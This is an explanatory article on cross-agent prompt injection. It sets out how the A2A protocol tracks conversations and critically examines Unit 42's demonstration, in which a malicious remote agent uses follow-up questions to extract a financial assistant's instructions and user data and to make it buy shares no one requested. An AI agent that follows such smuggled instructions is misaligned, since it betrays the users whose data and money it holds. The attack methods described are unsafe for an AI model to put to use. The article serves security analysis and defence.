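# Cross-agent prompt injection: malicious instructions in the conversation memory that AI agents share

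## What is prompt injection, and what changes when agents talk to each other?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Someone with no authority over the software writes text that the model reads and treats as an instruction. David C dates the name to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Most early research concerned a single model. Since then, companies have started to connect their AI systems through open protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A), so that one company's system can hand part of a job to another's. The messages between these systems are also text, and in cross-agent prompt injection a model picks up an instruction from them, just as it could from a web page.

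### Agents, tool calls and the context

An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and can call tools. Suppose a financial assistant manages a customer's investments. It can read the portfolio and buy shares, and it asks another company's research assistant for market news. Both assistants come from a demonstration that Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published in October 2025. The financial assistant is the *client agent*, which starts the exchange and delegates work, usually on a user's behalf. The research assistant is the *remote agent*, which receives the work over the network and replies.

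The model inside an agent can only produce text, so it needs other software to buy shares. A *tool call* is text in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, such as the share-buying function, a company and a number of shares. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the function with the agent's permissions, and returns the result to the model. Structured calls of this kind arrived in 2023, according to *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), and turned chatbots into systems that could run a job from start to finish.

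Agents typically run in a loop. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) divides this loop into reasoning, action and observation. The model writes out what it should do next, emits a tool call and receives the result, then repeats these steps until the task is finished. When the customer asks for a briefing on market news, the financial assistant's model emits a call addressed to the research assistant, the software sends it, and the reply comes back as an observation. To the model, a conversation with another agent therefore looks much like using a tool. In the activity log of Unit 42's financial assistant, the whole exchange with the research assistant appears as alternating function calls and function responses.

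Everything the model reads before its next step is its *context*. The software assembles it afresh each time, from these parts:

- the system message, in which the operator sets out the agent's role and lists its tools
- the user's request, and any earlier turns of the conversation
- the model's own earlier output, including its tool calls
- the results of those calls, which is where web pages, emails and other agents' replies come in

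A template then combines all of this into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model operates on, with special markers that label each part as system, user, tool and so on. Hofer and colleagues stress that only these markers separate the parts. The model's architecture processes the user's words and the words in a tool result through the same attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it.

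### Why any text can act as an instruction

The labels are supposed to rank messages by authority. The system message outranks the user's message, which outranks a tool result. The model should use a tool result as information and never follow instructions in it. Developers train models to respect this order, but a model may not rely on the labels to work out whose text it is reading.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this directly in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a passage had carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With correct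 labels, the classifier gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. The probability was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text, so it depended almost entirely on the text's style. The detailed test covered one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers report that style also outweighs labels in the other models they checked. If they are right, a sentence in a news summary that reads like a customer's request can acquire some of a customer's authority, whatever its label.

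The success rate of prompt injection varies widely between models. Hofer and colleagues ran an automated search in which one model writes candidate injections and revises them based on the target's responses. It succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in roughly 5% against OpenAI's GPT-5. Resistance does improve, but a 5% success rate is still high for an agent that can spend a customer's money.

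Older kinds of software had a similar problem, which developers have mostly solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is command and which is data, so that the database engine cannot execute the data. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because they have no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token in a sequence. Developers can try to add the distinction by training a model to prefer real instructions or by marking untrusted passages more clearly. He expects such methods to make attacks less likely but doubts that they will ever end them.

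His preferred comparison is with the *confused deputy*, a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into using its privileges. The financial assistant fits this description well, since the customer gave it the right to buy shares. An attacker who gets an instruction into its context needs no password or access to the customer's account, because the assistant already has that access and can use it. On this view, the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

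### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who enters text that overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to make the model drop its assigned task or reveal its hidden system message. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) traces it to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and locates the conflict at a single point, between the operator's trusted instructions and the user's untrusted ones.

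Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced *indirect* prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observed that a model that fetches outside material will read text its user never wrote, so an attacker can place an instruction where the model is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant, which could run in the browser's sidebar and read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. The paper also describes injections that arrive by email, and small ones that tell the model to fetch a larger set of instructions from elsewhere.

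In a direct attack, the user works against the operator of the software, whereas in an indirect attack the user is usually the victim, along with anyone whose data the agent can reach. The indirect attacker may have no access to the system at all. Greshake and colleagues compared retrieving untrusted text to running untrusted code. In a passing remark about future malware in 2023, they also mentioned that a model in one application could write an injection into memory that other applications share. Agent protocols have since made it ordinary for agents to write to shared memory, though without the malicious intent.

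### State and trust boundaries

A *stateless* service handles each request separately and keeps nothing afterwards. The research assistant is stateless if it answers a question and then discards both the question and the answer. A *stateful* service retains information from the exchange, so later messages can depend on earlier ones. This would let the assistant ask which industries the customer cares about and continue from the reply. A series of exchanges linked in this way is a *session*. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that A2A allows both kinds of service, so a remote agent may send back a single reply or open a longer task.

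An attacker who takes part in a conversation can read an agent's last answer and adapt the next message to it, while one who plants instructions in a document gets a single chance and has to guess in advance what the agent reading it will be doing. Unit 42 rests much of its case on this point and contrasts A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that connects an agent to tools and data. Unit 42 says MCP servers generally run isolated tool calls without any session history and generally have no AI model behind them. But Lotfi and colleagues note that a version of MCP with a fully stateless core was still a release candidate under community review in mid-2026, which suggests the contrast was less sharp in 2025 than Unit 42 described.

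A *trust boundary* is the line between the components that one party controls and those it does not. If one administrator runs all the agents in a system, they are inside a single boundary, and Unit 42 considers the risk lower there. The financial assistant and the research assistant belong to different companies, so a trust boundary separates them. The company behind the financial assistant can read its own logs and change its own instructions, but it sees only the messages the research assistant sends and a description of its skills written by the other company. A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without exposing their reasoning, memory or tools to each other, partly to protect their owners' intellectual property.

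Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, use the same term more narrowly. They give every agent its own trust boundary, which specifies the other agents that may send it messages. If six agents work inside one bank, every message between them crosses a boundary in this sense and is a candidate for checking. Under Unit 42's usage, none of those messages crosses a boundary, so a designer might conclude that checks belong only at the outer edge.

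### Three ways an instruction can arrive through another agent

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe cross-agent injection as one compromised agent putting instructions into messages that other agents read. They list it beside "data-borne" injection, through web pages and emails, and "protocol-level" injection, through malicious tool descriptions or responses sent over MCP or A2A. The categories overlap, since a malicious agent's reply over A2A seems to be both cross-agent and protocol-level. Their description also leaves out an attacker who compromises no agent but writes into a conversation that agents share. Defined more broadly to include this case, cross-agent prompt injection is prompt injection in which the malicious instruction reaches an agent through another agent's messages or through a context they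 share. Attacks that fit this definition can differ considerably in what the attacker controls.

The attacker may own the remote agent. In Unit 42's demonstration, the research assistant is malicious from the start and works against the financial assistant while appearing to serve it. The attacker must first get the victim to connect, by offering something useful or imitating a known service. The malicious agent can then use its own language model to write each reply to the victim. An agent that has behaved well for months poses the same threat once an attacker acquires it or it receives a hostile update.

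An honest agent run by an honest company can also deliver the instruction. The research assistant reads a news article containing planted text, and part of that text ends up in the summary it sends back. Paul and Nandy study this sort of attacker, who controls content that at least one agent processes but controls none of the agents. In their opening example, a compliance agent reads a tool result containing an order to approve everything and passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, which forwards it without checking it. Paul and Nandy call such injections invisible to defences at the edge of the system because the message travels on internal channels. That is true of the later hops, but a filter on incoming tool results could still catch the original text when it first arrives.

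In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested planted text that orders each agent to repeat it, so that it copies itself down a chain of agents with jobs such as reading, summarising and editing. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written than when every agent saw the full message history. With partial histories, one agent that fails to pass the text on breaks the chain, whereas a full shared history puts the text in front of later agents anyway. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer models, though the reason for it should. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about shared scratchpads and session memory, where every later agent starts from one agent's corrupted notes. Separate agents with separate histories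 would contain the damage.

The remaining possibility is that the attack comes from another of the research assistant's many clients. This client is properly logged in and has no connection to the financial assistant, but it writes into the conversation that the financial assistant opened. The research assistant then answers the financial assistant based on a history that includes the other client's messages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the A2A specification makes this possible because it does not tie a conversation to the client that started it. A similar problem can arise when several people share a conversation with an agent. MITRE's *Thread*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel, where one participant's malicious message can alter how the agent later treats everyone else.

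All of these cases can look the same to the financial assistant, as a reply from the expected partner over the expected connection. That is a reason to judge a defence against each one separately. Proof of the sender's identity, for example, helps against an impostor but not when the genuine partner has read an article containing malicious instructions.

### The names in use

The literature uses several overlapping terms for these attacks. *Cross-agent injection* is the broadest. *Agent session smuggling* is Unit 42's term for a remote agent inserting extra instructions into a session that a client agent opened. *Prompt infection*, from Lee and Tiwari, means an injection that copies itself from model to model. *Context poisoning* refers to the result of an attack and doesn't require a second agent. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers any manipulation of an agent's context that persistently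 changes its behaviour, whether through its memory or earlier messages in a thread. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate entries for memory and context poisoning and for insecure communication between agents, and a single smuggled instruction can reasonably count under both.

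## How does the Agent2Agent protocol remember a conversation?

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a set of rules for the messages that agents send each other over the web. A conversation can have an identifier, which a client agent attaches to a later message to continue the conversation. The protocol itself has no storage, so any memory of the conversation is in the software at either end, and the two records can be quite different.

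### Origin and present use

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it on 23 June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version, 1.0, was released on 12 March 2026. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, now gets individual fields wrong. Unit 42's demonstration predates version 1.0, but contextId and taskId, the two identifiers that matter most here, already existed. By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo (2026) in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*.

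In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by any single vendor.

It is hard to say how much agents use the protocol. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. A week later the Google Open Source Blog put the number at over 100 technology companies. Neither figure measures traffic between agents, and both come from promoters of the protocol. However, Google, Microsoft and AWS have built A2A into their cloud platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes its use on Huawei phones, where the built-in assistant, Celia, hands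 long-running jobs to agents inside apps.

### How A2A differs from MCP

MCP, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. The application contains an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server. According to *A2A vs. MCP* (Tamasevicius, 2026), the server can offer tools (functions that the model can call), resources (data that the model can only read) and prompts (templates that a user can invoke). The financial assistant might use MCP to look up a share price in a database. It would use A2A to ask the research assistant for a market briefing, and the research assistant would decide how to produce it. The research assistant may well call several MCP servers to do so, but the financial assistant would not see those calls.

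The two protocols now also treat memory differently. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to link one call to the next now issues an explicit identifier, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Adoption of the revision was still limited when Tamasevicius published his guide that September. Only 22 of the 487 MCP endpoints he probed implemented its new discovery method. A2A, by contrast, still builds conversations into its message format.

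### The objects that agents exchange

Because agents in A2A do not see each other's internal workings, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes only what passes between them:

- An *Agent Card* is a file in which a remote agent states its identity, skills, address and login requirements. A client usually fetches it from a fixed web address, and since version 1.0 the owner can sign it cryptographically.
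- A *Message* is one turn of communication. It has a role, which identifies the sender, and one or more Parts.
- A *Part* is the smallest unit of content. It holds exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.
- A *Task* is a unit of work with its own identifier, a current status and, optionally, a history of messages.
- An *Artifact* is something a task produces, such as a report or an image. It also consists of Parts.

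The role field shows only which direction a message was sent, not whether a person wrote it. "User" marks any message from the client to the remote agent, and "agent" marks any message in the other direction. If the financial assistant's model composes a question itself, the question reaches the research assistant with the role "user", just as the customer's own words would. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, a team at Eon, a cloud data company, describes a related problem it had when it moved parts of an internal assistant behind A2A. The team reports that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking. It also found too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

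The specification recommends that agents deliver results as artifacts and use messages to communicate about the work. This separation is only partial, because a remote agent can answer a simple request with a single message and create no task. Questions and progress updates are also messages. The client model receives all of this as text, so a program that inspected only the artifacts would miss much of it.

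### The states of a task

When a client sends a request, the remote agent can reply with a message, which completes the interaction, or with a task. A new task is normally SUBMITTED and then WORKING. It ends in one of four terminal states: COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED. The remote agent interrupts the task with AUTH_REQUIRED when it needs credentials and with INPUT_REQUIRED when it needs more information. The specification also defines a ninth value, UNSPECIFIED, for a task whose state is unknown.

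To ask a question during a task, a remote agent changes the task's state to INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches a message with the question. The client replies with a new message that has the same taskId and contextId, and the remote agent resumes work. Ghumare points out that, by default, the client's original call does not return until the task has finished or been interrupted. The question therefore comes back as the result of that call, where the client expected an answer.

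The remote agent can then ask something else. The protocol sets no limit on the number of rounds, so the exchange continues as long as the remote agent keeps asking and the client keeps answering. A developer can add a limit to the client, and the client can ask to cancel the task, though the specification does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

The client agent's model can answer an INPUT_REQUIRED request itself, although the specification describes INPUT_REQUIRED as a need for additional *user* input. The reply has the same role whether the model or a person writes it. If the research assistant asks which industries to cover, the financial assistant may find the answer in the customer's portfolio and send it without showing the question to anyone. This is convenient when the question is reasonable, but it also lets a remote agent converse with the client agent for several turns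 while the customer sees only the final result.

Once a task reaches a terminal state, nobody can reopen it, and sending it another message produces an error. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* (2025) explains that this keeps each request linked to a fixed set of outputs. The client can continue the conversation by starting another task under the same contextId.

### contextId and taskId

A taskId identifies one job and a contextId identifies the conversation around it, which may include many jobs. What happens to a client's message depends on which of the two it contains:

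- With neither, the message opens a new conversation. If the remote agent generates a contextId, it must include it in the reply.
- With a contextId alone, the message starts something new within an existing conversation.
- With a taskId alone, it continues that task, and the remote agent works out the conversation from the task.
- With both, they have to match. The remote agent must reject the message if the task belongs to a different conversation.

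Only the remote agent can create a taskId. A client may propose its own contextId, but the specification discourages this unless the client understands how the remote agent will process it. A remote agent that cannot accept the proposed value must return an error rather than substitute another. These rules do not specify which client owns a conversation.

Suppose the customer asks the financial assistant for a briefing on market news. The assistant passes the request on, and the research assistant needs to know which industries to cover. The exchange takes two turns, and these are the fields that link them:

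| Field | First request | First reply | Second request | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contextId | absent | ctx-1 | ctx-1 | ctx-1 |
| taskId | absent | task-1 | task-1 | task-1 |
| State of the task | none yet | INPUT_REQUIRED | unchanged on arrival | COMPLETED |
| Content | request for a briefing | question about industries | two industries | the briefing, as an artifact |

The second request may contain only the names of two industries. To understand it, the research assistant must use the identifiers to find the earlier request and its own question.

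If the customer later wants more detail on one company, the financial assistant sends another message with ctx-1 and no taskId, since task-1 is closed. The research assistant then creates task-2. A2A Protocol's page illustrates the same pattern with a client that asks an image generator for a picture of a sailboat, then asks it to make the sailboat red. The second message doesn't include the picture. It has the original contextId and an optional field, referenceTaskIds, that points to the finished task, and the remote agent has to work out which boat the client means. The agent returns the new image under a new taskId in the same conversation.

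### What the client can see of the history

A task can include a history field containing the messages that the agents exchanged while the task ran. A client that retrieves the task can set historyLength to request at most that number of the most recent messages, or set it to zero to request none. If the client leaves historyLength unset, the remote agent returns its default number of messages, which may be all of them.

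The historyLength setting affects only the copy of the conversation that the remote agent sends to the client. If the financial assistant sets it to zero, the research assistant can still keep every message and give all of them to its own model on the next turn. A low value saves bandwidth and keeps some repeated text out of the client's context, but it removes nothing from the remote agent's records.

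The history may also be incomplete. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the remote agent decides which messages to store in it. Passing status updates and messages from before the task began may be missing. A client that reads updates over a live connection can also miss some if the connection drops. The specification therefore tells clients not to rely on messages to deliver critical information, or on the history to preserve it, unless the two parties have separately agreed otherwise. This makes the remote agent's history a poor substitute for a company's own log of everything its agent sent and received when the company investigates a suspicious exchange.

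Version 1.0 added an operation that lists tasks and can filter them by contextId. Before that, a client that lost its taskIds also lost the work, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. The list is supposed to include only the tasks that the logged-in client may see. But the specification intentionally lets several clients follow the same task, for example so that members of a team can watch a long job.

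### Two separate memories

The briefing leaves traces in two places. One is the history the research assistant keeps under ctx-1, on its owner's servers. This history probably includes the request, the question, the answer and the finished briefing. It may also include material the agents never sent each other, such as the news articles the research assistant read. The specification lets an agent use a contextId to maintain its internal state, conversational history or language model context, and the client cannot inspect any of these directly.

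The other memory is the financial assistant's own context, which the research assistant's replies enter as the results of tool calls. A2A has no rules about this memory. The software around the financial assistant decides whether to copy a reply in full, shorten it or drop it later. As long as the text remains in the context, the model reads it again before every step.

Some of the same sentences are in both places, but they are separate copies, so deleting one doesn't delete the other. If the financial assistant opens a new A2A conversation partway through its session with the customer, the research assistant may start afresh, but its old replies are still in the financial assistant's context. Conversely, if the customer closes the chat and starts another, the financial assistant's context is emptied, but its software may have saved ctx-1 and attach it to the next request. The research assistant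 then answers based on a conversation that is no longer in the financial assistant's context.

An attacker who owns the research assistant can put text directly into the financial assistant's context with every reply. An attacker who is just another client of the research assistant can reach only the history under ctx-1, so the attack depends on the planted text changing what the research assistant sends to the financial assistant.

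### What the protocol leaves to developers

In the part of the A2A specification on multi-turn conversations, most of the requirements, marked by "must", concern identifiers. A remote agent must give each task a unique taskId, return an error for a taskId that does not exist, and reject mismatched identifiers. The rules on memory are much looser. They use "should" for recommendations that an implementer can depart from for good reason, and "may" for free choices. All messages with the same contextId should count as one session, and a new task can inherit context from earlier ones. An agent may delete old conversations, and should document its policy if it has one.

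Two agents can therefore both comply with A2A and remember very different amounts. The sample server in Ghumare's guide remembers little. It stores tasks in the program's working memory, but passes only the text of the newest message to the agent that produces the answer. Unless that agent stores earlier messages elsewhere, it would have the names of the two industries without the request they belong to. Every message includes the contextId, but it has no effect on the answer.

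Other products connect the identifier to an actual memory of the conversation. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, maps a contextId to a thread, LangGraph's unit of saved conversation. MuleSoft, an integration platform owned by Salesforce, starts a new task with history from earlier ones, so closing a task does not keep its messages out of the next one. Vectara's implementation still follows version 0.3 of the protocol, and its *A2A Protocol* documentation describes tasks that belong to a session.

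These choices matter for security because an instruction can persist only where some software stores it and later gives it to a model. Text planted under a contextId would not affect the sample server's next answer, but an agent that reloads the whole conversation would read it on every turn. The Agent Card has fields for an agent's skills, supported formats and login methods, but no standard field for how much the agent remembers or for how long. A client agent's owner would have to look for that in the remote agent's documentation, which may not exist.

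## How does a malicious agent insert instructions into a session?

A remote agent can reply to a request with a question, and the client agent can answer without involving its user. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated that a malicious remote agent can use these exchanges to give the client agent instructions of its own. Jay Chen and Royce Lu wrote the report, *When AI Agents Go Rogue*. The technique, agent session smuggling, has three steps:

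1. The client agent opens a session by sending the remote agent a normal request.
2. While it works on the request, the remote agent sends the client agent extra instructions over several turns.
3. The remote agent returns the answer that the client agent originally asked for.

The final step helps conceal the attack because a customer who asked for a news briefing receives one, leaving no failed task to investigate. The attack is compared to smuggling because the extra turns come between a legitimate request and a legitimate answer. According to Unit 42, the attack can corrupt the context, steal data, or trigger tool calls that the user never authorised. Unit 42 built one demonstration of data theft and one of an unauthorised tool call.

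### Getting the victim to connect

The client agent must choose the attacker's agent before the session can begin. According to Unit 42, a rogue agent can attract clients with an Agent Card whose name and skills resemble a legitimate agent's, or whose name is a slight misspelling of the legitimate one.

A malicious agent can put instructions in its card, because the client agent's model may read the card's description of the remote agent before the client sends any request. Unit 42 says that an attacker can also write the card's skills and examples so that the client agent includes sensitive context or credentials in its requests.

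Neither demonstration tests how an attacker gets a victim agent to connect, because Unit 42 built both agents and connected them itself. Unit 42 still considers the barrier to the attack low, because an attacker only has to convince the victim agent to connect. That seems right for an agent that picks its partners automatically from a public directory. A company that connects its assistant to a short list of known suppliers would be harder to reach, and the attacker might have to compromise one of them.

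### The test setup

The components appear in Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of the report. Both agents used Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and communicated over A2A. Unit 42 adapted them from examples that Google supplies with ADK.

| | Financial assistant | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the attack | victim | attacker |
| Role in A2A | client agent | remote agent |
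| Starting point | financial-advisor example | data_analyst example |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Tools | get_portfolio, get_profile, buy_stock, sell_stock | Google Search |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the smaller and cheaper of the two models, so the attacker did not need a stronger model than the victim's. Unit 42 mentions no brokerage account behind the buy_stock tool, so the purchase was presumably simulated. The researchers followed the conversations in ADK's developer interface, which shows every internal action an agent takes.

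### Drawing out the assistant's data

In the data-theft demonstration, the customer asks the financial assistant to retrieve the investment portfolio and profile, then requests a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passes the news request to the research assistant, which asks a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions. The financial assistant gradually reveals its chat history, its system instructions, and a list of its tools in its answers. The list includes each tool's schema, which specifies the tool's name and the arguments it accepts.

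The financial assistant's activity log has the request to the research assistant in row 10 and the final result in row 28. The 17 rows in between alternate between calls and responses, so there were probably about eight exchanges. After the attack, the research assistant's log contained the financial assistant's capabilities and tool schemas, and the entire session history.

The order of the customer's requests probably made the leak worse. When the customer asked for news, the financial assistant's context already contained the portfolio and profile as tool results, so the research assistant obtained them with the rest of the history. Stricter permissions on get_portfolio would not have helped, because the customer had legitimately asked for that data and the research assistant got it by questioning the financial assistant, without calling the tool.

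### Buying shares

The other demonstration aims to make the financial assistant call buy_stock without the customer's knowledge or consent. The customer again asks for news, and the financial assistant delegates the request to the research assistant, which sends back what Unit 42 calls additional processing requirements. These have nothing to do with the news, but the financial assistant complies and buys 10 shares for the customer. The research assistant also supplies the expected news summary.

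The request to the research assistant is in row 7 of the log and the legitimate response is in row 12. Unit 42 describes rows 8 to 11 as four additional actions by the financial assistant, but does not itemise them in its text. A screenshot highlights a call to buy_stock and the tool's response. If calls and responses alternate here as they do in the data-theft log, the likeliest sequence is as follows, though this is an inference:

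| Row | Probable content |
|---|---|
| 7 | request for news, sent to the research assistant |
| 8 | the research assistant's reply, with the additional requirements |
| 9 | call to buy_stock |
| 10 | confirmation of the purchase |
| 11 | another message to the research assistant |
| 12 | the news summary |

On this reading, the four actions are a single share purchase and the messages around it, and one malicious reply was enough to cause the purchase. The attacker needed a longer conversation to extract the data. The session still helped with the purchase, because it let the research assistant deliver the news afterwards and complete the job as expected.

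This demonstration assumes that the attacker already knows which tools the financial assistant has, from public information or from an earlier theft of its schemas. The other demonstration could provide this knowledge, since a stolen schema contains the tool name and arguments needed for a purchase. However, Unit 42 presents the two as separate scenarios and does not report a session in which the research assistant first learned about the tools and then used them.

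### Why the extra turns look like ordinary work

The financial assistant doesn't treat an extra turn as a separate kind of message. It has called an agent that its owner told it to use, and that agent has replied with a question, as remote agents often have good reason to do. The customer's briefing seems to depend on the answer, so a model trying to finish the task will tend to provide it.

The gradual approach also makes each question hard to judge on its own. A research agent might reasonably ask which industries matter to a customer. It could then ask which companies are in the portfolio, and then what else the assistant knows about the customer. Each question goes only a little further than the last, so no single message has to be obviously out of place, though someone reading the whole exchange would notice that the questions had stopped serving the briefing.

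A share purchase is harder to explain as part of a news request, but buying shares is one of the financial assistant's normal functions, and the call to buy_stock would look the same if the customer had asked for it. To refuse, the model has to keep track of who requested what. The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models do this poorly because they infer a passage's author largely from its style. Unit 42's own explanation is that developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with.

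*ASPI* (2026) provides some separate evidence that clarification is risky. It compared attacks on agents carrying out a task with attacks on agents seeking clarification. In all four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking), attacks on most models succeeded more often during clarification. Those agents were asking their own users questions, whereas Unit 42's financial assistant was answering another agent's questions, so the result makes Unit 42's account more plausible but doesn't test it directly.

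### Which messages carried the questions

Unit 42 does not say which A2A task state the research assistant used for the extra turns. INPUT_REQUIRED is the most likely one, because it exists for questions in the middle of a task. If the assistant used it, all the questions and answers belonged to the task that the news request had opened.

This is a reconstruction, and at least two others fit the published log. The research assistant could have sent its questions as plain messages without creating a task, or it could have completed a task after each question and relied on the financial assistant to start another under the same contextId. In each case, the financial assistant's log would contain alternating calls and responses.

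How the malicious agent asks its questions would matter to a developer who wanted to stop the attack. Software that shows every INPUT_REQUIRED question to a person would catch questions sent in that state, but would miss those sent in a plain message or a completed task.

Unit 42 says the research assistant injected all the interactions between the first request and the final response. But the financial assistant had to answer each question, so its software could have ended the exchange in any round.

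### The four properties Unit 42 claims

Unit 42 describes agent session smuggling as stateful, multi-turn, autonomous, adaptive and undetectable to end users. The demonstrations support some of these claims better than others.

Gradually extracting a system message through a series of questions would be difficult without a stateful session. The share purchase seems to have relied much less on the session being stateful.

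Unit 42 argues that multi-turn attacks are much harder to defend against, citing research by Nathaniel Li and colleagues at the AI company Scale. That research is about people who persuade language models to break their safety rules over several turns, whereas in Unit 42's case one agent manipulates another into misusing its data and tools. The finding may well apply to agents too, but Unit 42 did not measure whether several turns worked better than one in its own setup.

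Unit 42 calls the attack *autonomous and adaptive* because the malicious agent's model can tailor each instruction to the conversation and the user without the attacker present. Unit 42's text does not describe the instructions it gave the research assistant, so it is unclear how much of the questioning the model devised and how much the researchers had planned.

The claim that the attack is *undetectable to end users* is the broadest, and whether it is true depends on the product. A typical chat interface shows only the financial assistant's final response, not the calls that produced it. ADK's developer interface displayed the entire exchange, and the activity log recorded it, so the company that runs the assistant could find the attack if it looked. A customer could also notice the share purchase in their portfolio later, after the money had been spent.

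AG2, another agent framework, makes a similar choice about what to display. According to *Advanced*, part of AG2's documentation, when a remote agent asks for input in the middle of a task, the client software passes the question to a function the developer has written, then continues the same turn with the function's reply. The question does not appear in the final response text. In the documentation's example, the function waits for a person to type an answer, so someone sees the question. If a developer instead had the function generate the answer automatically, the user would see none of the exchange.

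### How much the demonstrations prove

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible in an ordinary setup built from public examples. In one scenario, an agent running a capable commercial model disclosed its system instructions and its user's data to another agent, and in the other it bought shares that nobody had asked for. A model of this kind therefore cannot be assumed to notice such requests reliably.

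Unit 42 reports no success rate and does not say how many attempts it made, so its published logs provide no basis for estimating how often the attack works. It also tested only one pair of models, both from Google. Hofer and colleagues found wide variation between target models, so results from one victim model are a weak guide to others, including later versions of Gemini.

Unit 42 also had no comparison condition. To measure how much the session contributes, a researcher could put the same instructions in one reply, in a series of replies, and on a web page, then run each version many times against the same victim. Unit 42 did none of this, so it shows that an attack can succeed within a session but only argues that the session makes the attack stronger.

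The result may also depend on whether the financial assistant had been instructed to confirm trades or keep its configuration private, which Unit 42 does not mention. An agent with neither instruction would be an easier target. The framework, the example agents and the models were all publicly available, but Unit 42 links to no code for its modified agents, so another team would have to rebuild the attack before testing it.

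Unit 42's parent company sells security software, and the report recommends several of its products as protection. A replication by someone with less to gain from the result would therefore be useful, particularly for the claims about how serious and how easy the attack is, though the commercial interest is no reason to doubt the logs. Press coverage does not provide one. DCOD, a French-language security site, retells the same two demonstrations and adds no tests. There was also little other research to compare the demonstrations with in October 2025, as *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) dates systematic work on A2A's security to 2026.

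Unit 42 said at the time that it had not observed the attack in the wild. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, has since claimed the first real-world case of one agent attacking another in a production system, a wider category that includes Unit 42's attack. He found the case in the code repository for the Python version of ADK, the framework that Unit 42 used.

### Whether A2A is at fault

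Unit 42 says agent session smuggling exploits implicit trust between agents rather than a vulnerability in A2A, and would affect any protocol that remembers recent interactions and supports conversations over several turns. Palo Alto Networks' companion article, *Safeguarding AI Agents*, likewise attributes the risks to how organisations implement and use the protocol. The article credits a coordination team from Google, which created A2A, so its judgement isn't entirely independent.

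The argument fits the demonstrations. In Unit 42's account, the financial assistant meant to contact the research assistant, and neither agent had to break a rule of A2A. Removing a remote agent's ability to ask questions would prevent this form of the attack, but would also prevent a research assistant from asking which industries to cover.

Lotfi and colleagues later identified gaps in the A2A specification. One is that A2A has no field to identify the original requester when a task passes through a chain of agents. A user may then receive a request for credentials that appears to come from a familiar agent, and the protocol provides no way to check which agent originated the request. Unit 42's demonstrations did not depend on this weakness, since only two agents took part and neither was mistaken about the other's identity. A2A can therefore have flaws of its own even if Unit 42 is right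 about session smuggling.

The attack is harder to start in a system where one administrator runs every agent, which fits Unit 42's lower estimate of the risk there. An outsider would have to take over an existing agent or feed it harmful text, because they cannot simply offer a malicious agent and wait for the system to connect to it. Once an agent has turned malicious, its questions would look as ordinary as the research assistant's did, and the other agents might have even less reason to doubt them.

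## Can one client write into another client's conversation?

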